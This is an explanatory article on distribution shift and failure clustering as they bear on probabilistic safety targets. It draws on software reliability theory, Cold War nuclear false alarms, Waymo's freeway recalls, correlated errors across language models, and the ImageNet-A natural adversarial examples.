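# Distribution shift between random failure and attack, and what it means for probabilistic safety targets

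## What lies between random failure and attack?

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which engineers build and test a system and the conditions it meets in use. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, and it includes ordinary changes such as nightfall for a camera or an ageing population for a hospital's risk model. It matters for safety because many safety targets set a maximum failure probability, such as one failure in a million demands. Testing supports such a number only to the extent that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

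Much real operation falls between random failure and attack. Reliability engineers usually treat failures as chance events with a stable rate. Security engineers assume an opponent who looks for the most harmful input, so an average failure rate means little to them. But fog, an unfamiliar kind of customer or a worn camera mount can raise failures far above the tested rate with no opponent involved.

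### Failure rates and independent draws

A demand is one occasion on which a system has to do its job, such as one road sign to read. The operational profile is the list of kinds of demand that the system meets in use, with the share of each. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails on one random demand from a stated operational profile. If kind i has the share wᵢ, and the system fails on a fraction fᵢ of the demands of that kind, then

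failure probability per demand = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Suppose a sign reader misreads 1 sign in 10,000 by day and 1 in 500 at night, and that 5% of its signs come at night. Its failure probability is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.002, or about 1 in 5,100. In a delivery fleet that meets half its signs at night, the same software would have a failure probability of about 1 in 950. A failure probability therefore means little without its operational profile.

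Estimating the number from tests also requires assuming that test demands and real demands are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Independence means the outcome of one demand carries no information about the next. A fixed distribution means the shares and the failure rates do not change. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the premise of traditional learning algorithms and adds that it rarely holds in real use. If the assumption holds, a system with failure probability p passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so about three million failure-free demands rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate worse than one in a million. Three million video frames from one sunny afternoon would establish far less, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and none shows rain.

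*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) limits safety claims to an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which developers declare a system fit to operate. Its example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, so no safety claim covers it. The claim does cover a rare sign inside the domain, even if the sign appears in only a few training images and the detector may never have learned it. Declaring a domain establishes where a claim applies, but not how often the system will meet hard cases there.

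### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, is a well-known statement of the opposite assumption. It concerns cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove identity or agree on secret keys. Anderson and Needham write that a protocol of two to five messages ought to be easy to get right, yet researchers kept finding errors in famous ones years after publication. They attribute this to an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare designing a protocol to programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", and contrast this with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that programming Murphy's computer means making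 a program work despite random errors and mistakes.

One of their cases shows how much the two assumptions differ. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while the mainframes ran overnight jobs, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder discovered that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN, and he taught the trick to others. Random damage to a card would almost never produce another customer's valid account number, so years of testing with random errors could have passed without an incident. The trick worked more or less every time for anyone who knew it, so the rate of loss depended on how many thieves had heard of it.

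Such flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. Anderson and Needham report that it took twelve years to find the error in one public-key protocol and seventeen to find an attack on another, which Needham had helped design. But they also cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which most actual security failures came from opportunists who exploited design and management blunders. Real opponents are often much less capable than the worst-case attacker, and a guarantee against every possible input may be stronger than a situation requires. One formal compromise is to limit the average failure rate in every subpopulation above a chosen size.

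### The forms of distribution shift

Tests draw pairs of an input x and its correct answer y from a joint distribution p(x, y). This factors into p(x), the distribution of inputs, and p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input. In use, the pairs come from some other distribution. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well neural networks perform over time, distinguishes changes in the inputs, in the answers and in the relation between them. Three further labels describe how a change comes about.

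- A changed input mix, or covariate shift, alters p(x) and leaves p(y | x) alone. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- Changed base rates, or label shift, alter how common each correct answer is. In CLINC, a collection of user requests that *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines, requests outside the system's scope make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture.
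- A changed relation between input and correct answer, or concept shift, alters p(y | x). Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If staff respond to a high-risk score with follow-up care that works, the same patient record no longer means the same outcome.
- Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time, as when a sensor mounting slowly degrades and the camera vibrates more each month.
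- A selection effect is a process that sends a system harder inputs than average without aiming to make it fail. Clinic staff who read the easy scans themselves and pass only the doubtful ones to the software produce one.
- People can also adapt to the system. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care and exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview.

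These forms overlap, and *Drift Happens* notes that they rarely occur alone. Another term, subpopulation shift, connects them to the operational profile. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change from a mixture Σ αᵢpᵢ(x, y) to Σ βᵢpᵢ(x, y). Each kind of case stays the same and only its share changes from αᵢ to βᵢ, as happened when the sign reader changed fleets.

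Selection deserves its own arithmetic, because test data always come from some selection. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) lets t stand for the variable that decides which cases end up in training and which in testing, and measures the shift as the number of bits that t carries about a case:

I(x, y; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t | x)

Here I(x; t) is the covariate shift and I(y; t | x) is the concept shift. If the selection is purely random, their sum is zero. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, where patients are selected for the data based on complaints of chest pain. These patients may differ from others both in their blood pressure and in how blood pressure relates to cholesterol, so a single selection can produce both kinds of shift.

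How much a developer can repair depends on the form of the shift. *Available Guardrails* studied classifiers that may decline to answer, and tracked precision (the share of given answers that are right) and coverage (the share of requests that get an answer). When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753. Reweighting the old data to the exact new base rates restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Changes in p(y | x) were harder to repair. If the inputs look the same as before, monitoring them cannot detect such a change, and only fresh labelled cases reveal it. At a shift severity of 10%, recalibration on fresh labels led the system to decline every request.

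### Who determines the inputs, and does the process respond?

Those names describe what changed. For a safety target, it matters more who or what determines the inputs, and whether that process responds to the system's weaknesses. A process that responds to them and one that doesn't can produce the same kind of change.

| Who or what determines the inputs | No response to the system's weaknesses | Response to the system's weaknesses |
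|---|---|---|
| Nature and equipment | Fog, a degrading sensor mounting, a failing chip | Microbes that evolve past a diagnostic test |
| Users and institutions | Clinic staff who pass on the doubtful scans | Applicants who learn which false answers get through |
| Opponents | Camouflage against human eyes | Camouflage tuned on a copy of the classifier |

A process can respond to a system's weak spots without intention. For example, microbes that a diagnostic test misses go untreated and spread. One way to check whether a process is responding is to imagine replacing the system with one that has different weak spots. If the inputs would have been the same, the process is not responding.

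Fybish and Susnjak draw a related line between exogenous shifts, which arise independently of a model, and endogenous shifts, which its deployment causes. They write the distribution that follows from deploying a model with parameters θ as D(θ), and define performative risk as the model's expected loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Under an exogenous shift, D does not depend on θ. When D does depend on θ, nobody need be searching for weaknesses. The triage system, for example, changes when and how patients arrive, and some of the new arrivals may be easier to assess than the old ones. An attacker, by contrast, moves D(θ) towards cases where the loss is high. For the left-hand column of the table, a tester can in principle write down the operational profile and measure a failure probability for it, but in the right-hand column the measured figure starts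 to go out of date as soon as the process has a system to respond to.

Camouflage is hard to class as either random failure or attack. Suppose an army hides its vehicles under nets and paint chosen to fool human observers, and the other side searches for them with a classifier trained mostly on images of uncovered vehicles. The army controls what the classifier sees and intends to deceive, but it did not consider the classifier and would have used the same nets against any other. For stating a failure rate, camouflage can therefore be treated like fog. Testers can photograph vehicles under copies of the nets, measure how often the classifier misses them, and expect that rate to hold while the nets stay the same. The rate would be useless against an enemy who tests patterns on a copy of the classifier and keeps the ones that fool it.

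Random failure and attack are hard to separate in practice. People and image classifiers may rely on some of the same cues, such as a vehicle's outline, so camouflage meant for one can also work against the other by chance. An enemy can also adapt to a classifier without knowing that it exists. If the classifier helps to choose targets, the surviving vehicles will tend to be those it missed, and crews who copy the survivors' camouflage nets will make their own vehicles harder for it to detect. A failure rate measured in the first month of a war could therefore be out of date by the third, even if nobody on the enemy side set out to attack software.

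### Three routes to a false nuclear alarm

Nuclear early warning provides real examples for several cells of the table. In 1980 the US system combined infrared satellites with radars, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) passed its analysis to three other command posts, including the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. Duty officers held a missile display conference when a signal needed checking. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to assess detections that might have threatened North America. The routine conferences began with real physical phenomena that the sensors detected, or with changes to the sensors' set-up. NORAD estimated that random faults in computers and communications equipment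 produced false data two or three times a year. Routine conferences therefore outnumbered these faults by roughly a thousand to one, but the ratio is imprecise because NORAD kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

The senators counted four alarms in that period that went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference. One came from a radar that misidentified a decaying rocket body as a launch, one from simulated data that somebody fed into the live computers, one from a failed chip, and one from a Soviet training launch from the Kuril Islands whose path seemed to point at the United States. The Kuril launch resembles the camouflage case because an adversary produced the misleading input, and nothing in the senators' account suggests that it was aimed at the warning software.

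The chip failure comes close to a pure random fault. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty circuit began to replace some of the zeros with 2s, and Hart and Goldwater report that it was random which post received the 2s and which fields they filled. In the early hours of 3 June the SAC display showed 2 missiles and soon afterwards 200, and SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The US Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, records that the SAC display then showed 2,020 missiles, while the Pentagon's showed 200 and later 220 that had supposedly landed already. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes, but officers had recognised the error much sooner because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers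 followed no plausible plan of attack, and the posts' displays contradicted one another.

Even the failures from this fault were not independent. The same component had put false missiles on two displays for a few seconds on 28 May, and it failed again on 6 June after NORAD restored the 3 June configuration to reproduce the error. That makes three failures in ten days, compared with the usual two or three a year, because a broken part stays broken until someone replaces it. NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* attributes all three to a bad chip. However, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, notes that stray 2s do not fully explain the 9,000 missiles displayed on 28 May or the 6 displayed on 6 June.

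The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began shortly after midnight, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's bunker south of Moscow received a satellite warning of one US missile launch, and then of others, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite Cosmos 1382, the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. Near the autumn equinox, high clouds over Montana could reflect sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it resembled the glow of a rocket motor. The designers had chosen a grazing angle of view so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight, but high clouds sit above much of the absorbing air. The presence of clouds is inferred, and the paper calls its account speculation. Podvig (2003) reports that later assessments blamed software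 that could not cope with sun reflections. This is consistent with the paper's account, with glare as the hard input and the software as the weakness it exposed.

No component had to break for this to happen, and the sun was not responding to anything. False launches from glare may have been very rare when averaged over a year, but during the minutes of alignment they came one after another as different clouds reflected the sunlight. They were also harder to dismiss than the American 2s. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the console gave the warning its highest reliability grade, and readings from other satellites matched it. The matching readings are hard to reconcile with the account by Forden and colleagues, in which satellites took turns on watch. Petrov judged the alarm false partly because he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Soviet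 engineers later modified the hardware and software to filter out such reflections, and from 1984 they apparently used a satellite in a different orbit for a second angle of view.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly distinguished equipment failures from real events that look like a launch. It judged that failures like the bad chip and the stray test data were preventable. But it expected that false launch indications from events like a decaying rocket body or an odd training flight could occur again, because no system can cover every exception.

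The remaining route is deliberate spoofing, for which the record contains a worry but no documented case. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come before it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reads this as concern about what people would now call a cyberattack. A competent forger would remove the clues that exposed the faulty chip by sending every post the same numbers in a believable sequence and, if possible, faking the sensor data too. An attacker who knew about the glare could wait for the equinox and launch while Soviet officers had reason to doubt their satellites. NORAD's rate of two or three random faults a year can't be used to estimate how often either plan would succeed.

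## Why do failures cluster when nobody is attacking?

Failures cluster when one condition makes many of them more likely at the same time. In 1983, for example, sunlight apparently caused several false warnings of missile launches, with no opponent involved. Clustering has four common causes: inputs differ in difficulty, hard conditions persist in time and place, some systems are used mostly when something has already gone wrong, and all copies of a system share its weaknesses. An average failure rate does not show how the failures are distributed.

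### Inputs differ in difficulty

Engineers who need a very low failure probability often build two systems, either of which can do the job. A nuclear reactor, for example, can have two separate protection channels, each able to shut it down. If each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this multiplication tends to underestimate the failure probability for software, even when the programming teams have no contact.

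Their argument starts from all the programs that teams might write to the same specification. Let t(x) be the chance that a program picked at random from this population fails on input x. If the inputs come from a stated operational profile, the average failure probability of a single program is E[t], where E stands for the average over inputs. Two programs picked independently both fail on a given input x with probability t(x) × t(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

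P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The last step rearranges the definition of variance, Var(t) = E[t²] − (E[t])². The term (E[t])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. A variance is never negative, so the independence prediction is never too high, and it is right only if all inputs are equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the prediction is too low, because a failure of the first program is evidence of a hard input, which makes a failure of the second more likely.

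Suppose t is 0.1 on 1% of inputs, such as road signs under snow, and 0.00001 on the rest. Then

E[t] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.001

E[t²] = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.00001² ≈ 0.0001

A single program fails on about one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about one input in a million. They actually do so on about one in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Nearly all the joint failures involve snowy signs, so further work on clear signs would hardly reduce them.

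Adding more programs to a majority vote helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, and calculated how many a majority vote would need in order to fail less than once in a billion inputs. It would need five if the programs failed independently, but seventeen under their model. On any input where more than half of the population fails, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

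In the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On average, three-version systems that used majority voting were still about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

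The model describes an average over all the pairs of programs teams might have written, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Engineers also can't use it to calculate a figure for a new project, because estimating t(x) would take many independently written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers can't multiply two failure probabilities of one in a thousand to claim one in a million, and have to measure the pair itself.

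### Designs that differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, that teams need not draw their programs from the same population. A project can require different programming languages, tools or test methods, so that inputs that are hard for one team are easier for the other. If method A has the failure chances tA(x) and method B has tB(x), then

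P(both fail) = E[tA × tB] = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if they tend to have trouble with different ones. When it is negative, joint failures are less likely than independence predicts.

In the road sign example, the benefit of using two methods depends on how much their hard inputs overlap. If method B has the same failure chances as method A, but its hard 1% is a completely different 1% of inputs, such as signs in low sun, both programs fail together on only about one input in 50 million. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, the figure is one in 20,000, only twice as good as when both programs use the same method. To reach one in a million, the methods could share only about a hundredth of their hard inputs.

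Mixing methods is still a reasonable choice. Since (tA − tB)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But if B produces much worse programs than A, two A programs can fail together less often than a mixed pair. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that when three versions take a majority vote, mixing methods can make the system less reliable even if all the methods are equally good on average.

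There is little evidence for negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and a negative one in data from a second experiment. The 2001 review calls the second experiment rather contrived and finds no justification for assuming a negative correlation in a real application. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse over time.

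Airbus used deliberately different software versions in the flight controls of its A320, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Copies and near-copies

Identical copies are the extreme case. A given program either fails on x or does not, so t(x) is 1 or 0, and t² equals t. Two copies that receive the same input therefore fail together as often as a single copy fails.

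In a fleet, the copies do separate jobs instead of backing each other up, and a shared weakness affects when failures happen. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each face one demand a day, with the failure chances from the example above. If hard inputs reach the robots independently, the fleet has about one failure a day. If a snowstorm instead gives every robot a hard input on one day in a hundred, the fleet has about 100 failures on that day and almost none on the others. The average is the same, but a repair crew that can handle one failure a day can't keep up with the failures from the storm.

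Large language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although no public statement links them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using two of the best models together may add less protection than their individual scores suggest.

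*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether majority voting improves accuracy. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper presents this as evidence that the group "knows" the answers. The evidence is weak, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions with four options. The vote's lower accuracy is better evidence of how the models fail, since we would expect it if many questions mislead most models at once.

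Checking the models' confidence may not reveal these shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 hard science questions. On six questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is small, and one comparison, with 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant.

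Most of these figures show which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by taking all pairs of answers with at least one wrong and measuring the share in which both are wrong in the same way. A system that compares two models and stops when they disagree does not catch these matching errors.

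### Hard conditions persist

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that successive inputs are independent draws, so their model leaves out time. But the same arithmetic works for one system on two demands in a row. Let t now be the chance of failure in the current weather, 0.1 in snow and 0.00001 otherwise, and suppose that the weather stays the same from one demand to the next. After a failure, the chance that the next demand also fails is

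E[t²] / E[t] ≈ 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1

Before the first failure, someone who knew only the long-run average would have estimated the probability of failure at 0.001. A single failure raises that estimate a hundredfold, to 0.1, because it indicates that it is almost certainly snowing.

How long a bad spell lasts depends on the application. Littlewood and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat successive demands on a reactor's protection system as independent, since they are likely to be months apart. But the same difficulty usually appears in consecutive frames from a car's camera. Trying again with a slightly different input sometimes helps. Littlewood and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Ammann and Knight in which such retries failed with a probability between 0 and 99%, depending on the fault.

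Hard conditions also last for a while in the same place. In May 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). A lane can stay flooded for hours, and every car that takes that road during that time encounters the same hazard.

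### A crisis brings more demands

Some systems do most of their work in unusual situations. A reactor's protection system acts only when the plant gets into a potentially dangerous state. Littlewood and colleagues report that the software-based system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to meet a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and that the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. These targets can be modest compared with the one in a billion per flight hour that regulators expect of aircraft flight controls because demands are rare, but each demand comes when the reactor is already in trouble. Tests that sample ordinary days at the plant would provide little evidence of whether the system meets its target.

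Other systems work all the time and get busier in a crisis. Suppose that a hard condition takes up a fraction q of the hours, and that demands arrive r times as often while it lasts. Its share of all demands is then

qr / (qr + 1 − q)

With q at 1% and r at 50, about 34% of demands occur in the hard condition. If the system fails on a tenth of those demands and almost never otherwise, its failure probability per demand is about 1 in 30. An engineer who based the operational profile on time, and so gave the hard condition a share of 1%, would have calculated 1 in 1,000.

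When a power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. On a normal day, scattered broken traffic lights would produce only a few requests. During the blackout, cars all following the same cautious rule sent requests to the same staff, and each car waiting for an answer could hold up the traffic around it.

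### Waymo and the construction zones

Freeway road works produced a different kind of cluster. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such event on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. In the April events, in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones separating a closed lane from the next one. Waymo traced the defect to software that failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

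After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again after 18 May and resumed it on 25 June with new software. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports another eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

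California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers both. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. The other concerned places where people direct traffic by hand, as police often do after a crash or when traffic lights are out. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and by its own figures its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

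The dates alone rule out independent failures at a steady rate. If thirteen events had fallen at random across the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more on one day would have been about one in two million. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that period, but even with only 20 days of driving the chance would have been about one in 50,000. Persistent closures and shared software are the obvious explanation. A closure can stay in place all night, and if one car misreads the cones, others with the same software may make the same mistake. The three cars near Burlingame fit this explanation well. The recall report does not record whether the seven cars on 18 May entered one closure or several.

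The counts can't show how likely a car was to fail at a closure, because the recall report doesn't include the number of closures the cars met or the number of cars that reached each one. If seven cars drove into a badly marked closure on 18 May and no others reached it, the software was almost certain to fail there. If 700 cars reached it in total, 99% of them handled it correctly. Total mileage would be a poor substitute for these numbers. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, so a rate per mile for the whole fleet would include many miles on which a car could not have met a freeway closure.

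Missing exposure data also make it hard to judge the June software. The count fell only from 13 events in 38 days in the spring to 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but the cars' chance of entering a closure they met could have changed much more. It would have fallen to about a twelfth if they passed ten times as many closures in the autumn, and risen about eightfold if they passed a tenth as many. The two counts also may not cover the same kinds of event, and Waymo had reason to look harder for new cases after recalling its cars over construction zones. To separate better software from changed exposure, Waymo would have to publish how many closures its cars met and how often they passed or entered each one.

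## What are natural adversarial examples?

A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified input that someone selected because a model gets it wrong. Researchers find these examples by searching through existing inputs, usually photographs, and keeping the ones the model fails on. Such inputs could turn up in normal use with no attacker involved, unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by slightly altering an input the model handles correctly until the model fails. However, nobody can calculate a failure rate from a collection of failures alone.

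### How researchers built ImageNet-A

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known collection, ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A builds on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, such as "dragonfly" and "park bench". Image classifiers had become so accurate on ImageNet's test photographs that some people called them superhuman. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected the test was too easy. Its photographs tend to be clear close-ups, and a classifier can often guess the object from the background, for example a cow from a green pasture.

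The researchers chose 200 classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle. They then downloaded photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people upload and label pictures of wildlife. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They kept at most 15 examples of each mix-up so that common ones wouldn't dominate. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

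The search for dragonfly images started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with classifiers reduced these to 8,925, and limiting repeats of the same mix-up reduced them to 1,452, from which the students chose 80. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs in total.

Ordinary classifiers were right at least 90% of the time on standard ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 was right about 2% of the time, although it was not used to select the photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at roughly 90%, based on their own graduate students. If DenseNet-121's errors had been independent of ResNet-50's, it should have got most of the photographs right. Its failure is strong evidence that the two classifiers share errors, and shared errors also cause redundant systems to fail together.

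Other models also misclassified most of these images, though fewer than ResNet-50 did. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, reached 6.1% accuracy, and a vision transformer, which processes images differently, reached 28.2%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised its accuracy from about 2% to 11.4%. Training it instead to withstand small malicious changes to images lowered its accuracy to 1.7%.

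A companion collection, ImageNet-O, tests whether a classifier becomes less confident when shown an unfamiliar kind of object. It has 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each of which a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of those classes. ImageNet includes triceratops, for example, but not *Tyrannosaurus rex*. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1% at detecting the unfamiliar objects, where random guessing would score 16.7% and perfect detection 100%. A system that hands over to a human when its confidence drops would rarely have done so for these photographs.

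### Why the photographs were hard

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that classifiers had learned to associate objects with their usual surroundings. The classifiers tended to label photographs of hummingbird feeders "hummingbird", and they associated snow with shovels. Colour and texture also seemed to mislead them. Across frames of one swimming alligator, the predicted class jumped between unrelated things, and the classifiers labelled other photographs of it as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

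In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested the role of the background in classification errors. They noticed that objects in ImageNet-A often take up a small part of a cluttered or unusual scene. For 100 random photographs, they made heat maps of the regions that contributed most to a classifier's answer. The classifier got 6% of the photographs right, and in about 70% of the errors the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

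They then trained detectors, which first locate objects and then classify them. Enlarging the input image raised one classifier's accuracy from 5.9% to 7.4%, and using the same network inside a detector raised it to 22.3%. A detector raised a stronger classifier's accuracy from 38.1% to 45.7%. Locating the object therefore helps, but the weaker model still got more than three quarters of the photographs wrong, and the stronger one more than half. When Li and colleagues cropped the objects by hand, existing classifiers still did far worse than skilled human annotators.

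### From 2% to 93%

Newer models get most of ImageNet-A right. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, report 92.6% accuracy for the largest version of a Meta model, slightly above the rough human estimate. The model learns from captioned images, without training on ImageNet's labels, and classifies a photograph by picking the class name that best matches it. Google's SigLIP2 reached 90.5% in the same comparison.

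Comparing three sizes of Perception Encoder gives some idea of what raised the score. All three trained on the same 5.4 billion image-caption pairs, and the two smaller models also learned from the largest.

| Parameters in the image encoder | Image resolution | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 224 pixels | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 336 pixels | 83.5% | 89.0% |
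| 1.9 billion | 448 pixels | 85.4% | 92.6% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 30 points from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 7 points on ImageNet. Model size and resolution increased together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed, but higher resolution should help with the small objects that Li and colleagues described. A final round of training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest model's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 91.2% to 92.6%.

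Some of the progress may come from overlap between training and test data. Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that training images collected from the internet may have a similar origin to the photographs in ImageNet-A. A model trained on a photograph and its caption may have memorized the answer.

### Artificial tests and real photographs

Developers often test robustness by altering existing photographs, such as by adding noise or simulated fog. These tests are easy to run, and they would be useful for setting safety targets if they predicted how a model handles real changes in conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether they do, using 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions.

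A model that is more accurate on standard photographs usually does better on unusual ones too, so they measured how far a model exceeded that expectation. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy under the shift, then

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy tend to reach under the shift. The correction matters because a model that falls from 90% to 76% is still more accurate under the shift than one that falls from 80% to 75%, even though it lost nearly three times as many points.

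One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set. Effective robustness on artificially corrupted images correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and the correlation for robustness to deliberate attacks was close to zero (−0.05). Most methods for improving robustness gave no benefit on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but at best it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and some models trained on 100 times the usual data showed no benefit.

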